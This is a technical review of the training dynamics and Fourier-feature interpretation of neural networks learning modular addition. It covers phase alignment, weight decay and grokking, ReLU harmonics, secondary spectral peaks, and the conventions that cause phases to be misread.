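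Two quantities that stay constant during training provide a check. The first is α² − 2β², whose rate of change is 4pα²β cos D − 4pα²β cos D = 0. The second is α²β sin D. The changing magnitudes contribute pα²(α² + 4β²) cos D sin D to its rate of change, and the changing angle contributes α²β cos D · dD/dt. These terms cancel only if the sign in the bracket is plus.

The second constant also shows that the phases align early, while the weights are still small enough for the equations to hold. Since α²β sin D cannot change, sin D must fall by the same factor that α²β rises. If both magnitudes start at the same small value κ and D starts at 90 degrees, then by the time β has doubled, α²β is 14 times its starting value and D is only about 4 degrees.

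If D starts above 90 degrees, the magnitudes shrink at first, but β never falls below 71 percent of κ. The magnitudes stop shrinking when D reaches 90 degrees, then grow back through the same values. If D starts at 120 degrees, for example, the magnitudes return to their original values when D reaches 60 degrees.

These rates depend only on the magnitudes and D, not on φ. Training therefore rotates each neuron's phase by an amount unrelated to its starting position, so if the phases of many neurons start uniform around the circle, they stay uniform. He and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely many neurons, φ ends up uniformly distributed with ψ = 2φ, the arrangement that cancels the leftover waves.

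### A race between two frequencies

For example, suppose a neuron with p = 23 contains two frequencies, both with α = β = 0.02. The first starts with a misalignment of 30 degrees and the second with 120 degrees. Solving the equations gives the values below. The last column is the first frequency's share of the two frequencies' combined input power.

| Time | First: α | First: β | First: D | Second: α | Second: β | Second: D | First's share |
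|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 30° | 0.020 | 0.020 | 120° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 8° | 0.020 | 0.020 | 59° | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.6° | 0.030 | 0.026 | 17° | 87% |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.0° | 0.045 | 0.035 | 6° | 99% |

The second frequency takes the first half unit of time to return to its starting magnitude. By the end it is nearly aligned and growing, but far too late to catch up with the first. Once a frequency is aligned, it grows faster than exponentially, since dβ/dt is roughly 2pβ² and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. According to the equations, the first frequency's magnitude would become infinite at time 1.38 and the second's at 1.96. In a real network the growth slows once the logits are large, because the softmax probabilities are then no longer close to 1/p.

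We can use these runaway times to compare the two advantages a frequency can start with. The next table gives the runaway time for different starting misalignments, relative to that of a frequency that starts perfectly aligned. All the frequencies start with α = β.

| Starting misalignment | Relative runaway time |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.02 |
| 60° | 1.08 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 120° | 1.45 |
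| 150° | 1.97 |

Doubling a frequency's starting magnitudes halves its runaway time. A misaligned frequency therefore ties with an aligned one if its starting magnitudes are larger by the factor given in the table. In the example, the second frequency would have won if its magnitudes had started more than 42 percent larger than the first's.

Misalignments below 60 degrees hardly matter by this measure. The magnitudes in a list of random weights vary much more, and at p = 23 the largest is typically about twice the average. Starting magnitude therefore probably matters more than alignment in ordinary networks, unless the misalignment is well above 90 degrees.

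He and colleagues prove their theorem only for the case where all frequencies start with equal magnitudes. In that case, the frequency with the smallest misalignment always comes to dominate, and the order of the magnitudes never changes. With high probability, this happens within a time of about (log p)/(pκ), so it takes longer when the starting weights are smaller. For unequal magnitudes, they rely on simulations, where the dominant frequency typically started with both a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's chance of dominating depends on its random starting values.

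The theory assumes a quadratic activation, but He and colleagues report that quadratic networks often train unstably because a few neurons with favorable starting phases outgrow all the others. ReLU networks train more evenly, but ReLU mixes frequencies in ways that don't cancel, so the proof of independent growth doesn't apply to them. For ReLU, they prove that if a neuron already has one frequency and aligned phases, the gradient at that frequency makes the two waves larger without shifting their phases. The gradient also adds small waves at harmonics of that frequency.

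### The spectrum during grokking

The equations assume training on the full table. When some pairs are missing, the products of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly, and the network can memorize the training pairs. To see how this affects the spectrum, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with p = 23 on a random 75 percent of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0. They tracked the average of |sin D|, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), and the average length of the weight vectors, and they divide the run into three stages.

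**Memorization (to about step 2,200).** The network reaches 100 percent accuracy on its training pairs and about 70 percent on the held-out pairs. The held-out accuracy also comes from memorization. The input weights are tied, so the network always gives (9, 17) the same answer as (17, 9), and about 72 percent of held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The network fails completely on the other held-out pairs.

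By about step 1,000, the network has learned the training pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, which count twice in the loss. Its accuracy on the other training pairs has dropped to zero by then. Held-out accuracy also drops from 5 percent to zero, since a held-out pair's mirror image is never one of the pairs that count twice. The network learns the other training pairs later.

During this stage of training, the phases become roughly aligned, the IPR rises substantially, and most neurons begin to show a dominant frequency. But sizable waves remain at other frequencies, and He and colleagues describe the result as a "perturbed Fourier solution" that overfits the training data.

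**Rapid cleanup** lasts until about step 10,000. The weights keep growing, so the network is still lowering its training loss. At the same time, weight decay shrinks the waves at the non-dominant frequencies, which makes the spectra cleaner. The loss on held-out pairs drops sharply, and held-out accuracy approaches 100 percent.

During the **slow cleanup** stage, the training loss is close to zero, so its gradient is weak and weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, the last traces of other frequencies fade, and held-out accuracy slowly rises to 100 percent.

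The Fourier measures therefore start to change well before the network generalizes, which makes them useful as progress measures. In this run, the disappearance of the other frequencies was a better sign of generalization than phase alignment. Alignment alone does not indicate generalization, since the phases were already roughly aligned when the network failed on every truly new pair.

The idea that the loss and weight decay play different roles is an interpretation of one run, based largely on whether the weights were growing or shrinking. Comparing runs that start from the same weights but use different amounts of weight decay would test it more directly. This idea cannot fully explain grokking, because Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay.

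### Weight decay as a threshold

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) give weight decay a different role. In their theory, it decides which neurons survive at all.

With weight decay, every magnitude also shrinks at a rate λ, so a frequency has to grow before the decay removes it. To account for the decay, one can replace the time t in the equations with (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ, however long training lasts. A frequency therefore takes off only if its runaway time without decay is less than 1/λ. In the example with two frequencies, a decay rate of 0.6 sets this limit at 1.67. The first frequency, with a runaway time of 1.38, would still take off, but the second, at 1.96, would fade away even if it were alone in its neuron. If every frequency in a neuron is too slow, the whole neuron shrinks towards zero.

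Their experiments with partly random training answers are consistent with this explanation. Without weight decay, the networks fitted every training example, including the random ones, but got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they got nearly everything right while still fitting the random answers. At 0.0005, they generalized and no longer fitted the random answers. At 0.001, they failed to learn. In the networks that generalized, the few neurons that outgrew the decay had concentrated spectra.

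### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang and colleagues also criticize He and colleagues for starting their analysis from the Fourier transform, because this assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data.

For a fixed first number x, each second number y in the full table goes with exactly one answer, x + y. We can write this as a p-by-p table of probabilities, with a row for each y and a column for each answer. Each row has one nonzero entry, 1/p, in the column for x + y, so multiplying a list of weights by this table shifts the list by x places and divides it by p. Wang and colleagues call such tables probability signatures and show that, for small weights, they determine the leading terms of the gradient.

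Shifting a complex wave exp(i w_k j) by any number of places only multiplies it by a constant. The waves are the only lists with this property for every shift, up to their overall size. If one rewrites the gradient in terms of these waves, it separates into one independent set of equations per frequency. For separate input weights with magnitudes α_1 and α_2, the misalignment follows

dD/dt = −C · (α_2β/α_1 + α_1β/α_2 + α_1α_2/β) · sin D

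where C is a positive constant. All the signs in the bracket are again positive. When α_1 = α_2 = α, the bracket becomes 2β + α²/β. Tied weights give 4β instead of 2β because both operands then act on the same list.

The two analyses thus agree on how a neuron develops. The criticism of presupposing the Fourier transform has limited force, because any list of weights has a Fourier transform, and He and colleagues prove that the frequencies separate. Starting from the data has the advantage of offering a way to find suitable waves for a task before anyone has looked at the trained weights.

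Wang and colleagues tested their simplified equations by running them alongside ordinary training of a network with p = 7 and 50 neurons, starting from identical weights. About half of the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the same frequency for 93 percent of those neurons. With only three possible frequencies, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The agreement is good, but it is based on about 25 neurons in a very small network and doesn't cover the half that did not settle. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

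### The end of training: margin maximization

The proof by Edelman, Morwani and colleagues shows that cosines with aligned phases separate right from wrong answers by the widest margin for their size. It does not describe how the weights change during training.

He et al. point out that the average lead, which gives the growth equations for small weights, is the same average margin that the earlier proof uses. So training starts by moving towards the kind of solution that that proof identifies as best.

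The margin proof describes the whole network's final weights, but it cannot predict which frequency a particular neuron will learn, how long that will take or whether training will reach the optimum. The growth equations do predict a neuron's frequency from its starting weights, but they stop applying when the logits become large.

The margin proof also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes squared lengths. In a quadratic network, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cubed length of its weight vector by eight, but the squared length by only four. A penalty on squared lengths therefore favours a few large neurons over many small ones, while a penalty on cubed lengths favours neither.

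### Neurons that never find a frequency

These theories describe what happens when a neuron keeps receiving useful gradients. A ReLU neuron can lose them, because its gradient is zero on every input pair where it is inactive. Memana (August 2026) used this to construct two cases in which a single neuron with separate input weights never develops a dominant frequency. Both cases hold for any prime p ≥ 5 when training uses the full table and no weight decay.

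In the first case, the neuron dies. Its two input weights for the number 0 are slightly positive, and all its other input weights are strongly negative, so only the pair (0, 0) switches it on. The correct answer for this pair is 0, but the neuron's output weight for 0 is negative, which lowers the correct logit. Training raises this output weight and also reduces the neuron's activity. If the output weight is negative enough compared with the activity, the activity reaches zero first. For example, suppose that p = 23, the neuron's two input weights for 0 are 0.1 each, its output weight for 0 is −0.5, and its other output weights are 0. When the neuron switches off, the gap between the output weight for 0 and the others has shrunk only from 0.5 to 0.48. The neuron then receives no gradient, so its weights never change again.

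Without their means, all three weight lists are now single spikes at 0. A spike contains every frequency equally, so each has a power share of

2/(p − 1)

This is 9 percent at p = 23, while the largest share in random weights averages 27 percent, so the neuron's spectrum is flatter than that of random weights. An exactly flat spectrum requires this perfectly symmetric start, which has probability zero under random initialization. But there is a positive probability of starting close enough to it to end in a dead neuron without one dominant frequency.

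In the second case, the neuron memorizes one sum. Again only the pair (0, 0) switches it on, but the output weight for 0 is much larger than the others, so the neuron raises the score of the correct answer. Its weights grow without limit, and the loss on 0 + 0 falls to zero. As the input weights for 0 grow, pairs such as (0, 5) reach the threshold for switching the neuron on. Crossing it would raise the score of the wrong answer, 0, for these pairs, so their gradients hold them exactly at the threshold. All other pairs keep the loss of a uniform guess. The power shares approach 2/(p − 1) from a range of starting weights, so a neuron with random starting weights has a positive probability of converging to a perfectly flat spectrum. The proof is in an appendix that Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

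Both constructions start with exactly one of the p² pairs switching the neuron on. This has positive probability, but if the input weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the probability is less than 1 in 15,000 at p = 23. It is this low because each of the 22 other first numbers can be matched with a different one of the 22 other second numbers, which gives 22 sums that share no weights and must all be negative. This bound covers only these two constructions, and neurons might fail to find a frequency in other, more common ways.

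The results also depend on an activation function that is exactly zero over a range of inputs. Memana extends the counterexample to smooth functions of this kind and to gradient descent with fixed steps. The extension does not cover softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that is positive everywhere, or optimizers such as Adam. In a wide network, a neuron that no input pair activates would be harmless because it adds nothing to any logit, but it would still appear in a plot of power shares as a neuron without a frequency.

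## What do the smaller peaks in a neuron's spectrum mean?

A smaller peak can be a remnant of unfinished training, a by-product of the activation function, or a useful part of the computation. Its size does not show which, because a wave with under 3 percent of a neuron's power can noticeably change the logits. Removing the peak is a better test. The network's answers improve if the peak was a remnant, barely change if it was a by-product, and get worse for particular inputs if it was useful.

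### Remnants of memorization

During memorization, a neuron's weights contain sizable waves at many frequencies, most of which later fade. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) measured how much harm these waves do. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons, separate weights for each input, and p = 97, and trained on 30 percent of all pairs. When they first reached 99 percent accuracy on the training pairs, they got none of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's three weight lists with pure cosines of height 1, using the frequency and phases of the dominant peaks. The rebuilt networks got 81 percent of the unseen pairs right.

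Part of this gain came from giving all the waves the same height. When Swaroop kept the trained heights and biases, accuracy was still 45 percent. The same procedure gave about 1 percent on random weights, so the procedure alone does not produce the right answers.

The neurons' spectra looked almost random at this point. The three lists had the same dominant frequency in only 16 percent of neurons, though by chance this would happen in about 1 neuron in 2,300. A single neuron's reading is therefore unreliable this early, but all the neurons' readings together already contain much of the solution.

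Smaller peaks can also persist because the network has memorized wrong answers. When Swaroop gave 30 percent of the training pairs random labels, the final networks got 0.4 percent of the unseen pairs right. Rebuilding the networks from their dominant waves raised this accuracy to 94 percent.

Some neurons, such as Memana's counterexamples, have no clear peak even in a finished network, but the network may still use them. Swaroop's ReLU networks had about 23 such neurons out of 256, and switching them off changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. In networks with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, there were only about 14, but switching them off lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 95.6 percent.

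### Harmonics that ReLU creates

Even if a ReLU neuron starts as a perfect pair of aligned cosines, the next training step adds harmonics. If the weights are small and training raises the correct answer's average lead, we can derive which harmonics it adds.

For the output weights, the push on ξ[j] is the sum of the neuron's outputs over all pairs with x + y = j, minus the mean. With tied weights, ReLU's linear half cancels in this sum, and the absolute-value half leaves a multiple of |cos(wj/2 + φ)|. Its Fourier series, without the constant, is

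(4/π) [cos(wj + 2φ)/3 − cos(2wj + 4φ)/15 + cos(3wj + 6φ)/35 − ...]

The output weights therefore receive every multiple r of the dominant frequency, with a size proportional to 1/(4r² − 1).

For the input weights, raising θ[j] slightly increases the neuron's output for every partner x that switches the neuron on. This changes the correct answer's logit in proportion to ξ[x + j], so the push on θ[j] is the sum of ξ[x + j] over those partners. Write u = wx + φ and v = wj + φ. Because the neuron is aligned, ξ[x + j] = β cos(u + v), and the neuron is on when cos u > −cos v. For large p, the sum becomes an integral over u from −(π − |v|) to π − |v|, which gives a multiple of

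|sin v| · cos v = (4/π) [cos v/3 − cos 3v/5 − cos 5v/21 − ...]

Shifting v by half a turn reverses the sign of this function, so it contains only odd multiples. The size of multiple n is proportional to 1/|n² − 4|. The same result holds for separate input weights of equal magnitude.

| Multiple of the dominant frequency | Push on input weights | Push on output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
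| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

These relative sizes describe the changes made in one small step, not the harmonics in the finished weights. If a step raises α by 10 percent, the third harmonic reaches about 5 percent of the new α. As harmonics build up, the weights move further from pure cosines and the formulas become less accurate.

He et al. observed this pattern in a ReLU network with p = 23 in which every neuron started with one frequency. After 30,000 steps, a neuron with frequency 1 also had small waves at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. Their Proposition 6.3 states the odd-only rule for the output weights, but in their experiment and the formulas in their proof, the rule applies to the input weights.

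The input formula also explains the shape of the trained waves. The push is zero at a crest, where v = 0. A neuron with its weight for j at a crest is on for almost every partner x, so raising that weight favours all answers about equally. The push is strongest 45 degrees from the crest, so the shoulders of the wave grow faster than its top and the crest flattens.

Swaroop found such flattened waves and described them as nearly square. In the widest networks, the third and fifth harmonics in the input weights averaged 0.22 and 0.07 of the main wave's height, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 for an ideal square wave. Other low multiples of the main frequency were between 0.04 and 0.06. About 68 percent of a neuron's input weights lay within 10 percent of its upper or lower level, compared with about 30 percent for a pure cosine. But the third and fifth harmonics together have only 5 percent of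 the main wave's power, and these waves are closer to a cosine than to an ideal square wave when compared by least squares.

The harmonics make little difference to the answers. Replacing all the weights of Swaroop's trained networks with pure cosines lowered accuracy on unseen pairs from 99.98 to 99.96 percent. Swaroop also proved that ReLU networks built from pure cosines with random phases reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

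In small networks, however, flattened waves may help slightly. Swaroop built networks with 128 ReLU neurons from scratch, and square input waves gave 80 percent accuracy, while cosines gave 75 percent. With 512 neurons, both were almost perfect. A harmonic can therefore be both a by-product and slightly useful. Each training step raises the average lead, so any harmonic it adds must help a little at first.

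### How harmonics wrap around

A harmonic often appears at a frequency that does not look like a multiple of the dominant frequency. Its position is the remainder of that multiple modulo p, or p minus the remainder if the remainder is above p/2. For example, if p = 59 and the dominant frequency is 22, the second harmonic is at 2 × 22 = 44, which appears at 59 − 44 = 15. The table shows the harmonics' positions for the four key frequencies in the main transformer of Yip and colleagues.

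| Dominant frequency | Double appears at | Triple appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 23 |
| 18 | 23 | 5 |
| 21 | 17 | 4 |
| 22 | 15 | 7 |

Subtracting from p also flips the sign of the phase, so the analyst must flip it back before comparing the phase with the dominant wave's.

When p is prime, every nonzero frequency is a multiple of every other, so calling a peak a harmonic means little unless the multiple is low. The odd-only rule is limited for the same reason. At p = 23, frequency 2 is both 2 and 21 times frequency 1, since frequency 21 appears at 23 − 21 = 2. The even multiples in the input weights are therefore very small at finite p, but not exactly zero.

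### A second peak that does useful work

In the transformers that Yip and colleagues studied, the second-largest peak in the input weights was at twice the dominant frequency in about 84 percent of neurons. If the second peak fell on one of the other 28 frequencies at random, this would happen in fewer than 4 percent of neurons. The phase of this secondary wave was close to 2φ + π, where φ is the phase of the dominant wave, with an R² above 0.9 for most key frequencies.

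The ReLU harmonics derived above cannot explain this peak, since they include no even multiples in the input weights. To see what the peak does, suppose that a neuron has the input weights

θ[j] = α cos(wj + φ) + ε cos(2wj + 2φ + π)

For the inputs x and y, the two secondary waves add up to

−2ε cos(w(x − y)) · cos(w(x + y) + 2φ)

This wave already contains the whole sum x + y and the phase 2φ, so ReLU does not need to double anything. ReLU's linear half passes on half of the wave, which matches the output weights' frequency k and phase 2φ. Unlike the linear half of the dominant wave, this contribution does not cancel between neurons whose phases φ differ by 180 degrees, because 2φ is the same in both.

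If the phases in a frequency group are uniform and ε is small, the average contribution per neuron to the logit of answer j is approximately

[(2αβ/3π) · |cos(w(x − y)/2)| − (εβ/2) · cos(w(x − y))] · cos(w(x + y − j))

Yip and colleagues integrated the secondary wave through ReLU on its own and found the same product of cosines, with the same minus sign.

The first term in the brackets is zero when x and y are half a cycle apart. The second is then at its largest, because cos(w(x − y)) is −1. The next table gives both terms in units of αβ for a secondary wave 16 percent as high as the dominant one.

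| Distance between x and y, in cycles | Dominant wave | Secondary wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The secondary wave weakens the signal where it is strong and strengthens it where it is weak. This helps overall because the loss depends most on the pairs with the smallest lead. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues write the square of a negative coefficient where the algebra gives the coefficient itself, so they count the reduction for nearby inputs as a gain.

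### What the logits show

Without the secondary wave, the logits of these transformers should be sums of |cos(w_k(x − y)/2)| · cos(w_k(x + y − j)) over the key frequencies. Yip and colleagues found that a formula without the first factor fitted better, which the secondary wave also explains. The formula with that factor comes from a proposed algorithm for modular addition called the pizza, and the formula without it comes from another called the clock.

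| What the formulas were fitted to | R² with the factor | R² without the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Absolute-value part of ReLU only | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The absolute-value part behaves as predicted for the dominant wave, and the linear half adds a correction that nearly removes the dependence on x − y. The expression in brackets above gives similar numbers. For a secondary wave 16 percent as high as the dominant one, R² would be 0.86 with the factor and 0.99 without it. With no secondary wave, R² would be 1 with the factor and 0.81 without it.

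Such a wave has only 2.6 percent of the dominant wave's power, so it is compatible with the dominant frequencies' high shares of power in the main transformer. An analyst who kept only the dominant frequency would retain nearly all of the variance but lose the part of the mechanism that handles inputs half a cycle apart, and would predict the wrong formula for the logits.

### Why the second peak may arise

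The equations for small weights treat all pairs equally. Later in training, pairs with a weak signal influence the gradient more, because a pair's influence is proportional to 1 minus the probability of its correct answer, at least if the wrong answers share the remaining probability evenly.

We can give each pair the weight 1 − c·cos(w(x − y)), which is largest for inputs half a cycle apart, and repeat the integral for the input weights. This adds the term −(c/4)·cos 2v and also changes the odd multiples. Since v = wj + φ, the new term is a wave at twice the dominant frequency with phase 2φ + π, as observed. If pairs half a cycle apart count 50 percent more than pairs with x = y, the push at twice the dominant frequency is already about 40 percent as strong as the one at the dominant frequency.

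This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by tracking the secondary wave during training. The phase cannot show whether the explanation is correct, because a positive constant in the neuron's input would add to the same harmonic with the same phase.

The explanation would fit the absence of a strong second harmonic in Swaroop's networks, which have separate input weights. The difference between a neuron's two input phases shifts its weak point, so no pair of inputs is weak for a whole frequency group, and a secondary wave has nothing to correct.

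The third-largest peaks in the main transformer of Yip and colleagues show a clear pattern in only one case. Some neurons with frequency 12 have a peak at three times that frequency, with a phase near the 3φ + π that the ReLU derivation predicts. Three times 12 is also twice 18, another key frequency. The shared embedding probably contains a wave at this frequency because the neurons with frequency 18 use it, which would also make it available to the neurons with frequency 12.

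### Testing a peak by removing it

To test whether a secondary wave matters, an analyst can subtract it from each neuron's input weights, leave everything else unchanged and recompute the logits for all p² pairs. In a transformer, the edit belongs in the multiplied-out table of input weights, because removing the frequency from the embedding would affect every neuron, including those where it is dominant or serves a different purpose.

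The logits should then be sorted by x − y. If the secondary wave works as derived, removing it will lower the correct answer's lead for inputs half a cycle apart at that frequency and raise it for nearly equal inputs. The logits should also become harder to fit without the factor |cos(w_k(x − y)/2)| and easier to fit with it.

Accuracy is too coarse a measure for this test. Yip and colleagues note that their network would still work with only the absolute-value part of ReLU, since the other key frequencies can compensate for a weak one. Their separate regression on that part is close to a removal test, but it leaves out the whole linear half of ReLU, not just the secondary wave.

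A useful control is to reverse the sign of the secondary wave instead of removing it. This would leave every magnitude and power share in the spectrum unchanged, but the wave would now lower the correct answer's logit for inputs half a cycle apart, where the dominant wave contributes nothing.

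## Which conventions and coordinates lead to wrong readings?

An analyst can compute every Fourier coefficient correctly and still misread it. Phases depend on where the residue numbering starts and which direction counts as positive, and a frequency's number depends on how the residues are labelled. Most mistakes about these conventions leave the magnitudes and power shares unchanged, so a clean spectrum does not rule them out.

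### Lists that start in the wrong place

Python numbers the entries of a list from 0, while many papers number them from 1. If an analyst mixes the two, the code treats the weight for residue 0 as entry 1, and so on. This shifts the whole wave one place to the right and makes every phase too low by w_k. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that shifting the residues by c places multiplies each complex wave by a constant of size 1, which changes phases but not magnitudes.

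The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ contains φ twice and ψ once, so a one-place shift in both layers lowers D by w_k. At p = 23 and k = 5, w_k is 78 degrees, and perfectly aligned neurons seem to supply only a fifth of their real signal. At k = 11, w_k is 172 degrees, and the same neurons seem to reduce the signal for the correct answer.

Pooling the frequencies hides the pattern. If all 11 frequency groups at p = 23 are equally large and perfectly aligned, the shift makes the average of cos D −0.05 and the average of |sin D| 0.66. Random phases would give 0 and 0.64, so the network appears to have no alignment by either measure. The mean resultant length L is more informative. It is still 1 within each group, and it is 0.67 for all the neurons together because the shifts cover only half the circle.

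Averaging exp(iD) within each group and plotting the angle of the average against k reveals the error. A correct reading of an aligned network gives zero at every k, while a shift gives a straight line whose slope shows which layers are shifted. With tied weights, each step in k changes the angle by −360/p degrees if both layers are one place out, by −720/p degrees if only the input weights are, and by +360/p degrees if only the output weights are.

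In a transformer, it is easy to shift only the input weights by mistake, because the embedding table has rows for symbols as well as numbers. For example, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) used 97 tokens for the numbers and further tokens for the operations. If a symbol's row comes first, each number's row index is one too high.

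If the symbol's row comes last and the analyst forgets to remove it, the list has p + 1 entries. The wave then doesn't complete a whole number of cycles over the list, and some of its power leaks to other frequencies. The leak grows with the frequency. At p = 113, a perfect cosine of frequency 14 would keep about 94 percent of its power at that frequency, but one of frequency 52 would keep only about half. If high-frequency neurons look less clean than low-frequency ones, an extra row may be the cause, and counting the rows would reveal it.

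### Opposite signs in the two layers

The transform can use either exp(−i w_k j) or exp(+i w_k j), but the plus sign gives −φ where the minus sign gives φ. Using the plus sign for both layers only changes the sign of D, so an aligned neuron still has D = 0. But if an analyst uses it for the input weights alone, the relation ψ = 2φ becomes ψ = −2φ, and an aligned neuron's D is −4 times its true input phase. Since that phase differs from neuron to neuron, D spreads around the whole circle even within one frequency group, so the two layers look unrelated.

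A scatter plot of ψ against 2φ shows the mistake, because the points lie on the falling diagonal instead of the rising one. If L is close to 1 for 2φ + ψ but close to 0 for D, that also shows that the two layers' phases were computed with opposite sign conventions.

Choosing the wrong DFT coefficient reverses the sign of the phase. A full DFT of 23 real weights shows a wave of frequency 5 as two equally high peaks, at k = 5 and k = 18, with phases of opposite sign. Code that searches all the coefficients for the largest may return either peak, because rounding errors can break the tie. If it picks different peaks for the two layers of some neurons, the scatter plot of the two layers' phases shows an X. Searching only from k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, which is 11 here, prevents this.

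Published phases also need to be converted to a common form before they are compared. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) applies the DFT to the output weights of a modular addition network and the inverse DFT to its input weights, because this simplifies the equations. In those coordinates, a neuron is aligned if its three phases sum to zero. The table shows how to convert phases from four sources to the form cos(w_k j + phase).

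| Source | Form of the waves | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop | cos(w_k j − φ) in both layers | Reverse the sign of every phase |
| Gromov | cos(w_k j + φ) for inputs, cos(−w_k j − φ) for outputs | None, since cos(−z) = cos z |
| McCracken and colleagues | cos(w_k(j − s)), with the shift s in residues | Phase = −w_k s |
| *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* | Inverse DFT for inputs, DFT for outputs | Reverse the sign of the input phases |

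In Gromov's output weights, copying the minus sign of the phase but not that of the frequency gives a phase with the wrong sign. McCracken and colleagues use whole-number shifts, which for a prime modulus p round each phase to the nearest multiple of 360/p degrees. At p = 59, the rounding error is at most about 3 degrees.

### Arctangents and sines

Leaving the minus sign out of φ = atan2(−g_sin, g_cos) reverses the sign of the phase, with the same consequences as using exp(+i). Swapping the two arguments turns φ into 90 degrees − φ, so aligned neurons appear to have D = 90 degrees.

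Fitting sines instead of cosines also puts D off by 90 degrees. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, for instance, writes its embedding as sine waves. Since sin z = cos(z − 90 degrees), an analyst has to subtract 90 degrees from each sine's phase before computing D. This error is the same at every frequency, unlike the error from a shifted list.

Errors from using the ordinary arctangent of −g_sin/g_cos are harder to catch. It returns only angles between −90 and 90 degrees, so about half of all phases are wrong by 180 degrees. In a network with tied weights, the errors in φ do not affect D, because D depends on 2φ and doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn. Each error in ψ shifts D by 180 degrees, so aligned neurons split into two clusters, at D = 0 and D = 180 degrees. The average of cos D then falls to about zero, but the average of |sin D| does not change.

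Angle ranges cause trouble too, since some papers give phases from −180 to 180 degrees and others from 0 to 360. The safest approach is to skip the separate phases and compute D from the complex coefficients. If c_in and c_out are a neuron's input and output coefficients at its dominant frequency, then

D = arg(c_in² · conj(c_out))

where conj reverses the sign of the imaginary part. With separate input weights, the product of the two input coefficients replaces c_in². The result is always a single angle in the standard range.

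Swaroop compared output phases with the sum of the input phases using a circular correlation coefficient, which also avoids wrap-around, and found 0.9986 for neurons with a clear frequency. However, the usual version of the coefficient measures each angle from the average of its list, so it would not change if all the output phases were wrong by the same amount. It is best to report the average direction of D as well.

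### Why "frequency 5" is not a shared feature

With one-hot inputs, we can rename the residues without changing the network, as long as the new names still add up correctly. Multiplying every name by the same number a works if a and p have no common factor, because ax + ay = a(x + y). With a = 2, for example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14.

Renaming the residues by multiplying them by a, modulo p, moves the weight for residue j to position aj and turns frequency k into k divided by a, modulo p. At p = 23, multiplying the residues by 5 turns frequency 5 into frequency 1. The magnitudes do not change. The phases change only if the new frequency is above p/2, because replacing it with its equivalent below p/2 reverses the sign of both phases. Aligned neurons stay aligned whether or not the signs reverse.

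McCracken and colleagues use this symmetry to compare neurons from different networks by rearranging each neuron's inputs so that its frequency becomes 1. Their printed formula has the multiplier and its inverse swapped, so it would turn frequency f into f².

If p is prime and all the starting weights of a layer come from the same distribution, training on the full table does not favor any frequency. So if two runs both learn frequency 5, their features are not meaningfully more alike than if one had learned 5 and the other 9. Ratios between frequencies are more meaningful, because renaming the residues preserves them. The main transformer of Yip and colleagues used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 at p = 59. Multiplying the residues by 12 turns these into 1, 28, 13 and 8, so a second network with frequencies 1, 8, 13 and 28 has learned an equivalent set. The number of frequencies, the power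 shares and the misalignments can also be compared directly.

When p is not prime, renaming cannot remove every difference between frequencies, because it preserves the common factors of k and p. At p = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has only six different input weights, one for each remainder modulo 6. No renaming can turn it into a neuron with frequency 1, whose weights generally differ at every residue.

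Adding a constant b to every name does not preserve addition. With b = 1, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 4 + 5 = 8, which is false. The two inputs together add 2b to the sum, but the answer's name increases by only b, so a shifted list makes aligned neurons look misaligned. If the answers' names increase by 2b instead, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and D stays the same. If the two inputs have separate weights, their names can shift by different constants, as long as the answers' names shift by the sum of those constants.

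*Additive energy and Fourier complexity of graphs* (2026) proves a similar rule for networks of numbered points. Renaming x as ax + b rearranges the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, but b affects only their phases, so a plot of magnitudes cannot show a constant offset. A harmless renaming can also rotate all the phases at a frequency together, so a single input phase is meaningless by itself, and only D and the differences between phases within a group are worth interpreting.

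### Different weights, same neuron

Even with the labels fixed, different weights can compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights doubles its output, and halving its output weights then restores the original logits. A ReLU neuron with α = 2 and β = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as one with α = 0.5 and β = 2. Neurons are best compared by the size of their contributions, αβ for ReLU and α²β for the quadratic activation, because such rescaling doesn't change these products.

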